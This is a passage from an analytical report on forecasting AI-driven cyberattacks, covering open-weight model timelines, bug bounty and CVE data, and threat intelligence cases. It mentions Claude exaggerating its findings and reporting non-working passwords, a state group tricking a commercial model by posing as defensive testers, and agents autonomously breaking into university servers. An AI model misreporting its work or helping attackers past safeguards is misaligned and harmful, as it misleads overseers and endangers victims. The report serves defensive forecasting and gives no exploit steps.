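Capable groups may not have to wait for open weights. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic reported in November 2025 used a commercial model, and Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group tricked the model by presenting the work as defensive security testing. State groups also have experts who can make up for a weaker model's mistakes. For them, the relevant date may be a closed model's general release.

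How well this argument applies to the strongest models depends on their safeguards. The group used a product that any customer could buy, which doesn't show that it could have used Mythos Preview in April. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models, but those techniques were simple, and a state has the resources to develop better ones.

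Most criminals have the opposite reason to ignore the open-weight date: their current methods work, and a gang that can log in with a stolen password gains little from a Firefox exploit. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 81% of intrusions with a human at the keyboard involved no malware.

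Criminals may still use agents without learning how they work. Koch expects sellers to package AI tools as services, as they already do with ransomware, so that buyers don't need to understand the model. In Koch's forecast from 2026, help with combining exploits arrives in 6 to 18 months and packaged agents in 18 to 36 months. These are one researcher's judgments, but they suggest that most criminals will adopt the capability well after it becomes available.

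### Installed attack tools as a sign of uptake

Forecasters can look for earlier signs of adoption, of which online discussion appears first. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. By June 25, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, a consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Installing a tool takes more commitment than talking about it, though.

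ARTEX is a freely available framework that lets a language model run penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner has authorized. Security companies have also linked it to real intrusions. Each operator controls it through a web console, and researchers can recognize exposed consoles by their shared icon. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed consoles between June 1 and November 24.

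The developer removed the code from GitHub on October 8, but 7,596 of the consoles first appeared after that, so the removal clearly failed to stop the spread. It may not have caused the surge, because growth was already under way. Fewer than ten new consoles a week had appeared in August, but the total had reached 831 by October 8. After the removal, growth reached 900 to 1,300 new consoles a week.

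Not every installation was used in an attack. Many of the consoles belong to researchers and companies' own testers, and some operators surely tried the tool once and gave up. The median console stayed reachable for only eight days. The count is also based on internet addresses, so a console that moved to another server was counted twice. On the other hand, the count misses operators who hid their consoles, as careful attackers would.

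Consoles that stay online for a month are a better sign of serious use. There were 1,458, or 17% of the total, but that share is too low because the total includes consoles that first appeared in the last 30 days of the data. At 900 to 1,300 new consoles a week, about 3,900 to 5,600 were that new, and roughly a third to a half of the rest stayed online for at least 30 days. Some of these also belong to legitimate testers, so a forecaster would want to match them with attacks on real victims.

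The count is more useful for estimating how quickly people adopt a tool. ARTEX went from almost no users to around a thousand new consoles a week in about two months, so the adoption delay can be that short when a tool is free and easy to install.

### A dated estimate

One example is the ability to turn a recent patch for a browser or operating system into a working exploit without expert help. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported in June that the model had built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and 8 from 21 patches for the core of Windows. We can therefore date the capability to between April and June. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, attackers would get it between August 2026 and January 2027.

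The actual date fell at the early end of that range. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks. The Firefox test later showed that the model had this ability for at least one major browser, so the remaining steps can start from late August. Attackers may not yet have the capability for Chrome.

The adoption delay of 2 to 9 months used in the benchmark-based estimate still looks reasonable for early adopters. ARTEX supports the lower figure, but the upper one is still an assumption. Koch's 6 to 18 months can serve as a rough delay for most criminals, although Koch was forecasting from early 2026 rather than from the release of a particular model. The time investigators need to notice stays at 1 to 2 months.

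| | Capable groups using closed models | Early adopters of open weights | Most criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model available | June to July 2026 | late August 2026 | late August 2026 |
| Adoption delay | 2 to 9 months | 2 to 9 months | 6 to 18 months |
| Time to notice | 1 to 2 months | 1 to 2 months | 1 to 2 months |
| Visible in real attacks | September 2026 to June 2027 | late November 2026 to late July 2027 | late March 2027 to late April 2028 |

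The estimate for capable groups assumes that they can get around the safeguards on a model like Fable 5. If they can't, they have to wait for open-weight models, like other attackers.

Because the release date of the weights is known, the range for early adopters now ends about three months before the October 2027 estimate, which was based on the general lag. Uncertainty about adoption accounts for seven of the range's eight months, so better evidence on how quickly attackers change their tools would narrow the forecast more than another benchmark would. If some attackers still take 600 days to replace their tools, as in the older records, their use of this ability might not be visible until mid-2028.

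Criminals running GLM-5.3 can't have caused the rise in exploitation in 2026. Google's count of exploited flaws rose by two-thirds in the eight months to the end of August, and GLM-5.3's weights came out only in the last days of that period. Attackers may have used closed models or weaker open ones, or had more flaws to choose from. Any effect of open-weight models as capable as Mythos Preview would appear only in later counts.

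## Reading bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure data

Attackers rarely publish what their agents find, but security researchers do, because companies pay them for flaws and credit them by name. These researchers use the same kinds of agents on the same software, so their reports can show what agents do to real targets before any attack becomes public.

### How a bug bounty works

A company that offers a bounty first publishes its scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for and the testing it allows. A researcher who finds a flaw within that scope sends a report with the steps needed to reproduce it. The company, or a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that runs the program for it, then triages the report by repeating the steps, rejecting the report if it is wrong, checking whether someone else reported the flaw first, and rating the flaw's severity. The company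 pays for the first valid report of a flaw, and the payment rises with severity and can range from tens of dollars to tens of thousands.

Accepted bug bounty reports look like a better leading indicator than benchmark results. The software is real, nobody planted the flaws, and an attacker who found one first could have exploited it. The judges have no interest in making a model look good, and the company has to pay for every report it accepts.

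Six measures are worth tracking, but each can change for reasons other than better agents.

| Measure | Sign of better agents | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | More of them | More agents running, or more programs to test |
| Validity rate (valid reports as a share of those judged) | A higher rate | Stricter checks before submission, or duplicates that count as valid |
| Severity | More critical and high ratings | Researchers choose more sensitive targets, or the finder does the rating |
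| Payout | More money per flaw | Companies raise their prices, or one large award dominates |
| Time to find | Less time per flaw | Easier targets, or searches that failed are left out |
| Share credited to AI | A larger share | Researchers become more willing to mention AI |

### An agent at the top of the rankings

In June 2025, an AI agent called XBOW, built by a startup of the same name, reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. According to the startup's own account, *The road to Top 1* (Waisman, 2025), the agent had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, which staff reviewed before sending. Companies had fixed about 130 of the reported flaws and accepted another 303. They had closed 208 reports as duplicates, 209 as "informative" (not a flaw they would act on) and 36 as not applicable. Most of the rest were waiting for a decision.

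XBOW's validity rate depends on whether duplicates count as valid. Companies had judged about 886 reports and accepted 433, or 49%. Counting duplicates as valid raises the rate to 72%. This rate is better for estimating the agent's skill, since a duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else reported first. The 49% rate is better for estimating how useful the agent was to companies.

First place on HackerOne is weaker evidence than either rate because HackerOne ranks researchers by reputation points, which build up with each accepted report. An agent that tests hundreds of programs at once can therefore outrank a person who finds three flaws that no agent could find.

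HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) reported $81 million in bounty payments over a year, up 13% from the year before. Fully autonomous agents had submitted more than 560 valid reports, a small number on a platform that receives tens of thousands a year. But in Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), 82% of the hackers surveyed said they used AI in their work, up from 64% in 2023. The share of bounty finds due to AI could therefore be tiny or very large, depending on whether it includes finds by people who used AI. Both reports predate Mythos Preview, so they are a baseline for measuring what happened later in 2026.

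### Putting a price on what agents find

Zhang, Ji, Menders and colleagues (2025) used past bounties to express agents' abilities in dollars. Their benchmark, *BountyBench*, has 40 flaws from 25 real systems. Companies had paid between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. Agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks: finding a flaw without being told where it was, exploiting a flaw from a description, and patching one.

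The best agent at finding flaws succeeded on 5 of 40 tasks (12.5%), which were worth $3,720 in bounties. The best scores were 67.5% for exploiting flaws and 90% for patching them, so finding flaws was by far the hardest job for these agents, which ran on models from the first half of 2025. These scores are too old to support a forecast about 2027, but the comparison between the three jobs would be worth repeating with current models and recent flaws.

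Adding up bounties distinguishes trivial finds from valuable ones better than counting bugs does, but a few large awards can dominate the total. The largest bounty in the set was about eight times the combined value of everything the best agent found. A bounty also reflects what a company is willing to pay, which may have little to do with what a criminal could earn from the same flaw.

### The flood of reports at curl

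The share of valid reports fell sharply at curl, the data-transfer tool, whose bounty had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000 since 2019. Daniel Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but below 5% did in 2025, as people sent in flaws that chatbots had made up. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026 to remove the incentive to send them.

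A falling validity rate doesn't mean that people using AI find fewer flaws. For example, using hypothetical report counts, a project learns of 15 flaws if it gets 100 reports and 15% are valid, but 20 if it gets 400 and 5% are valid. False alarms also hurt maintainers much more than attackers, who can test each idea privately and throw away the ones that fail.

Stenberg's opinion of bug reports made with AI improved as the reporters did. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), he described a long list of suspected problems from a researcher who used AI code analysis tools. The list led to about 50 fixes, mostly of ordinary bugs. By April 2026, he was saying that worthless reports had almost stopped and that good ones, nearly all made with AI's help, kept increasing.

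Curl is still a hard target for Anthropic's models. Mythos Preview had found only one minor flaw in it. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the curl project had judged 25 of the scanner's 34 published reports by early November, rejecting 19 and confirming six, all of low severity. That is a validity rate of 24%, but many other tools had already searched curl.

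### Big Sleep and Project Glasswing

Google's agent Big Sleep found its first real flaw in late 2024, in the database program SQLite, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In July 2025, Google said the agent had found another SQLite flaw that only attackers had known about and were likely to use soon. If Google was right, the discovery took a zero-day away from attackers. But Google's threat analysts had given the agent clues, so the case doesn't show how often an unguided search would do the same.

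Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, operates on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Several other partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

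Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for vulnerabilities. The May figures below come from that update and from a post on an Openwall (2026) mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Anthropic's open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that its models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
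| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, so they are a poor measure of anything but the model's output. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws the maintainer won't fix, so it can't be compared with the share of reports that a bounty program accepts. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

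The low number of patches drew criticism from the start. In May, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic answered that most of the reports were recent and that maintainers normally get 90 days, which was reasonable at that point. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

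By November, that answer no longer applied to the early reports, because everything reported by May 22 had passed the 90-day mark in August. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, only 39% of the flaws had been patched. The share could be higher if Anthropic missed some fixes or later removed duplicates from the early group. Anthropic's statement that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average is consistent with this, because that average includes only finished patches, not flaws still waiting for one.

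Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as fixed and about 1,650 as duplicates, which Anthropic defines as flaws that its own models found twice. VulnCheck calls the project's results a staggering failure, partly because of these figures, but it takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic's reports were waiting. The gap between 217 fixes in the ledger and 629 on the dashboard is harder to explain, so the patch count is uncertain until Anthropic reconciles the two.

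### Twice as many disclosures

CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and Anthropic's own scanning accounts for very little of the increase. At the January rate, there would have been about 40,000 disclosures in the first eight months, but Google's figures imply about 61,000. By November, VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 2% of the extra 21,000. Companies that search their own products with AI probably account for much more, but the amount is unknown.

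Public data understates AI's role in finding vulnerabilities, for two reasons that Markovic reports from Google's study. CVE records have no standard field for crediting AI, and cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE. These unrecorded fixes are among the best results for defenders, because nobody outside the provider has to install anything.

According to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), 50% of the flaws that Google could identify as probably found by AI allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the machine from elsewhere, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of these flaws Medium Risk, compared with 28% of the others, and 39% Low Risk, compared with 69% of the others.

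Those percentages leave about 3% for the top ratings in both groups. AI-found flaws were therefore more often medium than low, but no more often High Risk than the other group. High Risk flaws account for all of the growth in Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities. The headline comparison of 50% with 26% makes AI-found flaws sound more attractive to attackers than Google's risk ratings do.

Google attributes most of the difference to researchers' choice of targets, since they tend to point agents at infrastructure and sensitive permission checks. Labeling may add to the difference, because a startup that finds a serious flaw has a strong incentive to advertise its agent, while someone who finds a minor one with a chatbot may not mention the chatbot.

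### The BeyondTrust flaw

In early 2026, the Hacktron agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an outsider run commands on the product's server without logging in. On February 2, BeyondTrust patched the servers it hosts for customers, and on February 6 it disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-1731. Customers who ran the product on their own servers had to make sure the patch was installed, and Hacktron estimated that about 8,500 of these servers were reachable from the internet.

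Demonstration exploit code appeared on GitHub on February 10, and the monitoring company GreyNoise saw scanning for vulnerable servers a day later. Greig reports that Google saw six groups of attackers exploit the flaw, the first within four days of disclosure. The attackers gained wider permissions, stole data, and installed remote-control tools and cryptocurrency miners. CISA added the flaw to its catalog on February 13.

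An agent working for defenders had thus supplied attackers with an n-day. The discovery helped hosted customers without exposing them, because their servers were patched for them four days before the flaw became public. It exposed customers with their own servers, who had to install the patch themselves before any of six groups of attackers exploited the flaw.

The BeyondTrust case is poor evidence that attackers used AI, because working exploit code was public within four days. The flaw is also not typical of those found by AI, because attackers already wanted a way into this product. In December 2024, the US Treasury said that hackers it linked to China had broken in through BeyondTrust's service. According to Mascellino, Google describes confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

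### Do AI-found flaws lead to more attacks?

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. It compared this with its overall rate of 1.4% and concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely to be exploited than flaws overall.

The two rates cover flaws of different ages. The 1.4% divides all 495 newly exploited flaws, many of them years old, by the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the half-year, while the AI-found flaws were nearly all new. Leaving out flaws that had been public for over a year reduces the 495 to about 350, or 1.0% of new CVEs. Counting only flaws exploited within a month of publication leaves about 200, or 0.6%. The fair baseline is somewhere between these, so attackers exploited AI-found flaws at about 1.3 to 2.3 times the normal rate. But only 14 AI-found flaws were exploited, and the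 95% interval for their share, 0.7% to 2.2%, includes most of the possible baselines.

Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* compares new flaws with other new flaws and finds a larger difference. Attackers had exploited 4 of 185 AI-found CVEs (2.2%), compared with 208 of all 40,323 CVEs from 2026 (0.5%). Four cases are even weaker support than 14, and the interval around the 2.2% rate is 0.6% to 5.5%. Securin also found public exploit code for 15.6% of the AI-found flaws, against 4.1% overall. That difference deserves little weight, because agents often write an exploit when they find a flaw, and VulnCheck (2026) found that AI-generated code, some of it nonfunctional, made up much of 2025's growth in public exploit code.

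The two datasets suggest that attackers exploit AI-found flaws somewhat more often than other new ones, but the choice of targets could explain the whole difference. Hacktron searched a product that controls access to company networks. Anthropic searches many libraries and small tools that attackers can't easily reach, and attackers have exploited only 2 of its 442 CVEs, or 0.45%.

The test also came early. Glasswing began in April, and the large bug-hunting programs at Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May (CyberScoop, *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, 2026). Maintainers have 90 days to respond, so many of the flaws these programs found couldn't have become public by the end of June. Data for the second half of 2026 will be a much better test.

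Even a large rise in discovery could reduce attacks, because a flaw that defenders find is one that attackers can no longer keep as a zero-day. The effect of finding and disclosing one flaw is roughly

change in victims = (chance of exploitation after disclosure × unpatched victims) − (chance attackers would have found it × victims before a patch).

Before AI agents, attackers often wouldn't have found it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. Suppose the chance that attackers would have found a flaw is 5%, and that they would have hit 1,000 victims with it. Disclosure then prevents 50 expected victims. If attackers exploit 1.3% of disclosed flaws and hit 3,000 unpatched victims each time, disclosure causes 39, for a net gain of 11. If slow patching leaves 6,000 victims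 exposed, it causes 78, and the discovery has done more harm than good. (The numbers of victims are invented.)

Agents probably make it more likely that different people will find the same flaw independently, which strengthens the case for finding flaws first. At the July forum of the CVE Program, Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies that find a flaw internally and then receive a report of the same flaw from an outsider months later. If researchers' agents keep finding the same flaws, attackers' agents will too. Leaving a known flaw unpatched for months is then riskier than it used to be, even if nobody publishes the flaw.

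### Which measures deserve weight

The most useful measure for forecasting is the share of AI-found flaws that attackers exploit within a fixed period, such as 90 days from publication, compared with the share for other flaws of the same severity in similar products. It connects discovery to exploitation, and the comparison adjusts for researchers' choice of targets. Nobody publishes this measure yet, but VulnCheck's two lists contain most of the data needed.

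The best measure of capability would be how many valid reports per dollar successive models produce on the same software. The jump in flaws Mozilla found in Firefox comes close, although its two searches covered different versions and it may have spent more on the second. Duplicate reports from independent finders deserve more attention than they get, because they are the only public evidence of how often two searches find the same flaw.

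Leaderboard positions, total payouts, candidate findings and severity ratings assigned by the finder's own model should barely change a forecast. The number of CVEs shows how much work defenders face, but it predicts attacks poorly because attackers ignore nearly all of those flaws.

If patching were outpacing discovery, the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws would shrink, repeated searches of the same program with better models would find fewer flaws each time, and zero-day attacks would become rarer as defenders fixed the remaining flaws. But Anthropic's backlog tripled between May and November, and Google's monthly count of zero-days has risen, reaching 22 in August, by Mascellino's account. A fall in zero-days might take longer because software written before 2026 will remain in use for years.

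Defenders patch faster when the organization that finds a flaw also owns the code. Businesses used an Anthropic tool for scanning their own software to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its release. By the same date, volunteers had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found in open-source software. At the CVE forum, Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes. The risk of new n-days is therefore greatest in open-source projects with few maintainers and in products that customers have to update themselves.

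This risk may grow early in 2027. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline could push maintainers to patch sooner, but it could also make flaws public before a patch exists. It would also bring forward some disclosures from later in the year. A jump in CVEs that winter would therefore partly result from the new deadline and wouldn't by itself show that agents can find more flaws.

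## Reading threat intelligence reports

Bug bounty data shows what agents find when security researchers use them. To learn whether attackers use them too, forecasters have to rely on threat intelligence reports, which security companies, AI developers and governments publish about real attackers. Between November 16 and 27, 2026, Google, Amazon, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the cybersecurity agencies of Switzerland, Italy and Britain all described attacks by AI agents. So many reports at once could mean that attackers suddenly changed how they work, or that there were only a few incidents and many people were looking for them.

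### Who can see what

AI developers can read the prompts of people who misuse their models, so they often know exactly what the model did. But they rarely have access to the victim's network and may have to guess whether the attack worked. They also miss every attack that uses a competitor's model or an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine.

Incident responders such as Mandiant can examine the victim's computers but seldom get the attacker's prompts, and they work only for victims who noticed the break-in and can pay. However, they learn which methods keep coming up. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant, gives advice on cleaning up after intrusions that used ARTEX or similar agent frameworks. This suggests that responders have seen more than one such intrusion, because they don't usually write guides after a single case.

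Honeypots, which are vulnerable machines that researchers leave online as bait, record indiscriminate attacks but miss attacks on a chosen victim. Governments hear from victims who would never talk to a security company, partly because the law requires some of them to report. But governments publish few details, and small firms usually have no duty to report.

Investigators sometimes find the attacker's own server open to the internet. The server's contents give the fullest view of the attacker's activity, including the failures, but this evidence is only available for attackers careless enough to leave a server open.

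Google combined several of these in its May 2026 report, which used its own research, Mandiant's investigations and records of Gemini misuse. But Google didn't believe that the criminals with the AI-built zero-day had used Gemini, and it had no record of their prompts, so it had to judge AI's role from the exploit itself.

### A scale of evidence for AI involvement

The evidence that an attacker used AI ranges from a guess based on the attack's speed to a complete record of what the agent did. The table lists the types of evidence from weakest to strongest.

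| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or volume alone | Software ran the attack | Ordinary scripts are fast too |
| Style of the code | A model probably wrote or rewrote it | A person may have done the hard part first, and careful attackers remove the signs |
| Behavior in the victim's logs | Something reacted to errors faster than a person could | Investigators can't see what a person told the agent to do |
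| Recovered prompts or agent logs | What the attacker asked for and what the agent did | Fragments may leave out failures or human help |
| The whole attack system, or the AI developer's records | Goals, steps, failures and human instructions | The attacker may have used other tools too, and outsiders usually can't check the records |

The scale applies only to AI's involvement. Strong evidence that an agent ran an attack may not help establish who was behind it or whether a person could have done the same.

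Code style is also becoming less useful as evidence that an attacker needed AI. An exploit in a model's typical style was notable when few programmers used AI. AI now writes so much ordinary code that an attacker's script will often look machine-written even if the attacker could easily have written it by hand.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese state-sponsored group had strong evidence of AI's role because Anthropic had records of the group's sessions with Claude Code. People chose the roughly 30 targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation. The agent did most of the work between those decisions. According to Anthropic, the group got into only a few of the targets.

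Security researchers soon raised doubts. Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other companies could search for in their own logs. It also gave outsiders no way to check the link to the Chinese state. The attackers had mostly used ordinary open-source tools, and Anthropic itself said that Claude had exaggerated its findings and reported obtaining passwords that didn't work. Some critics saw the report as advertising for Anthropic's models.

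These are good reasons to doubt the attribution to China and the campaign's importance. They are weaker reasons to doubt that an agent did the work, because Anthropic could read the sessions, and reporting that its safeguards had failed was awkward for the company.

The estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work is less reliable, because it depends on what counts as a unit of work. If a person makes 4 decisions and an agent runs 96 commands, the agent has done 96% of the steps, but the 4 decisions may have required most of the skill.

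### A zero-day judged by its style

The zero-day that Google reported in May was in a popular web-based administration tool. An attacker with a valid username and password could use it to skip the second login check. Google worked with the vendor to disrupt the criminals' plan for mass attacks, and there are no known victims.

The evidence of AI use was in the exploit script, which had long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and a severity score that a model had apparently made up.

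The script supports Google's claim that AI helped write the exploit much better than its claim that AI helped find the flaw. A person has little reason to invent an official-looking severity score for a secret exploit, so a model very probably wrote or rewrote the script. But someone who already knew about the flaw could have asked a model for the code. Google argues that AI also found the flaw because it was a logic error, which language models are good at noticing and older automated tools tend to miss. Human researchers find such errors too, so this is only weak evidence that AI found this one.

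### Two attack systems left exposed

Google found exploit_agent, the attack system it described on November 16, on an exposed server, connected to several commercial and locally run language models. The system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, wrote an exploit when it found a likely flaw, and ran the exploit automatically. A person had set it up and supplied the access keys, but nobody had to approve the attacks. Riley adds that its settings file included a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". This sounds like a chatbot's instruction to its user, so AI may also have helped build the system.

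The server also held data stolen from victims, mainly French websites. An exposed system with stolen data on it is near the top of the scale. But the same server held scripts for guessing passwords and removing rival attackers' tools, so some of the data may have come from older methods. Riley's account omits the number of victims and the time from patch to exploit. The system clearly automated the work, but we can't tell from this account whether it attacked faster than a skilled person would have.

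Amazon's case is better documented. On September 10, its analysts found an online control panel that had no password. The panel was for Cairn, an open-source framework for agents that run penetration tests, and it contained the operator's prompts and the agents' full history. The operator had given the agents the addresses of universities in East Asia and told them to get control of the servers, and the agents chose the methods.

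At one university, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, free software for labeling medical scans. The flaw lets someone without an account write files to the server. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the agents used it in a later session to get full control of that server. The operator then connected the agents to a second university that ran the same software. Amazon believes they broke in there the same way but hasn't confirmed it. Based on the language of the prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets, Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker was linked to China. It didn't identify a group or a government.

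The history also shows how often the agents failed. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes one attempt in which the agents took 148 actions over 16 hours, even trying the old Log4j flaw, and failed. In another, they spent over six hours testing more than 30,000 username and password combinations, none of which worked. An investigator with only the first university's logs would have seen one impressive success and none of the failures elsewhere.

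News reports made the agents look faster than they were. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, points out that Dark Reading's headline described the agents as taking full control of the server in 11 minutes. According to Amazon, the agents took 11 minutes to go from studying the application's interface to writing files on the server, during a campaign of about 48 hours, and got full control later. The target, MONAI Label, was also easy to attack because it runs without a login by default and its newest release dates from 2024.

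CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on November 23 and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026). The maintainers had corrected the source code by then but had not released a fixed version to install. If CISA had listed the flaw in 2027, it would clearly have counted as one of the ten entries that the autonomy question requires, because there is public evidence that agents ran the exploitation, even though a person chose the targets.

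It is also the best case so far for the counterfactual test. Without agents, probably nobody would have looked for the flaw, though a skilled person could surely have found it. Amazon found no earlier mention of it, and few attackers would have spent days studying a niche medical tool by hand.

### Campaigns known from the victims' side

The evidence is weaker for the larger campaigns. Attackers first exploited the two flaws in PaperCut's print servers as zero-days in late August 2026. After the flaws became public, researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, used language models to build working exploits within a day. The campaign that hit hundreds of organizations came next. According to Riley, GreyNoise found that the attackers became administrators of one organization's whole network within minutes.

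AI is suspected of writing the exploits in that campaign, and people may have done everything else. Riley reports the use of language models as a belief and gives no basis for it. The belief is plausible because the researchers succeeded with models that attackers could also have used. But AI was not essential, since other attackers already had an exploit before the disclosure.

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across several kinds of system. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, published it on November 24. The agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces, which puts the evidence around the middle of the scale. The study's listed topics mostly cover what attackers do around or after a break-in, such as stealing passwords and moving through a network,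 so it is better evidence that agents run intrusions than that they exploit new flaws. Its summary doesn't give the number of victims.

Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks that used AI agents, the first in the country. Four of the five succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water suppliers, and two of those three succeeded but caused no major disruption. The agency says such agents find weaknesses and carry out attacks on their own. It hasn't identified the victims or the attackers, and it hasn't published logs that would show what people did. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that the agency named ARTEX as an example of an attack agent, not as the tool used in these cases.

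Four successes in five reported attacks don't establish that agents succeed 80% of the time, because organizations are far more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. In its first notice, on November 24, the agency said the agents had got in every time. Two days later, its director said they had succeeded in four out of five attacks. The figure may have changed because a fifth organization came forward to report a failed attack.

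Two other governments described something similar that week. Italy's national response team had seen agents break into many systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, mostly through old weaknesses such as default passwords and badly configured systems. Many of these attacks would not appear in any count of exploited vulnerabilities.

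Across these cases, the evidence of AI use is strongest where the known damage is smallest. Amazon had the agents' full history, but that case had only one confirmed victim. The PaperCut campaign had hundreds of victims, but there is little public evidence that it involved AI.

### An 89% rise in what?

A percentage increase, like a single case, doesn't show how common AI-assisted attacks are. CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report put the yearly increase in these attacks at 89%, which could be a rise from 9 attacks to 17 or from 9,000 to 17,000. As a share of all attacks, it could be a rise from 1% to 1.9% or from 30% to 57%, and these would call for very different forecasts.

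The definition matters just as much. ITPro's headline *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* comes from Google's researchers. If they are right, the share can hardly grow under a loose definition, but it could be tiny under one that requires an agent to have run the attack.

The count also depends on how well analysts recognize AI. Suppose AI-assisted attacks grew by 20% in a year, while the fraction that analysts recognized rose from 20% to 31.5%. The recorded number would grow by a factor of

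1.2 × (31.5/20) = 1.89

which is an increase of 89%, mostly from better detection. (These figures are invented.)

Others repeat the 89% figure less carefully. Tech Jacks Solutions cites it beside CrowdStrike's 42% increase in zero-days exploited before disclosure and presents the first as the mechanism behind the second, but the fact that both numbers rose doesn't establish that. The size of the zero-day increase also depends on whose count is used, since Google's rose by only 15% from 2024 to 2025.

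The Swiss agency also said that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October. This at least has a clear meaning, but it doesn't measure how much the tools are used, and one popular tool can do more damage than many unused ones.

To give a usable percentage, a report would need a sentence like "We investigated 400 break-ins, looked for agent activity in 300 of them, and found it in 24." That would be 8% of the break-ins checked, and the company could repeat the measurement a year later.

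### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to miss it

Most threat intelligence is partly marketing. On the day Google published its November findings, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presents a Google product as the answer to autonomous attacks. Unit 42's article has links to fifteen of the company's products and services above the findings. Both companies gain when customers worry about AI attacks, though that doesn't make their findings false.

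The wording of threat intelligence reports is a poor guide to the pace of change. In November 2025, Google announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse" because some malware had begun to use language models while running. In May 2026 it described AI use on an "industrial scale", and in the title of its November 2026 report it said that agent activity had crossed "a Significant Threshold". Google announces new stages so often that it would probably have announced one in any year.

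Google's observations did change, however. In February 2026, it said attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents. In the spring, a criminal used an agent framework built around a coding chatbot to plan and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. Google's September report on that case, covered by SiliconANGLE, still said the company had seen no fully autonomous attacks. Google has an incentive to raise alarm, yet it had twice reported that something was not yet happening, which makes its November report more believable.

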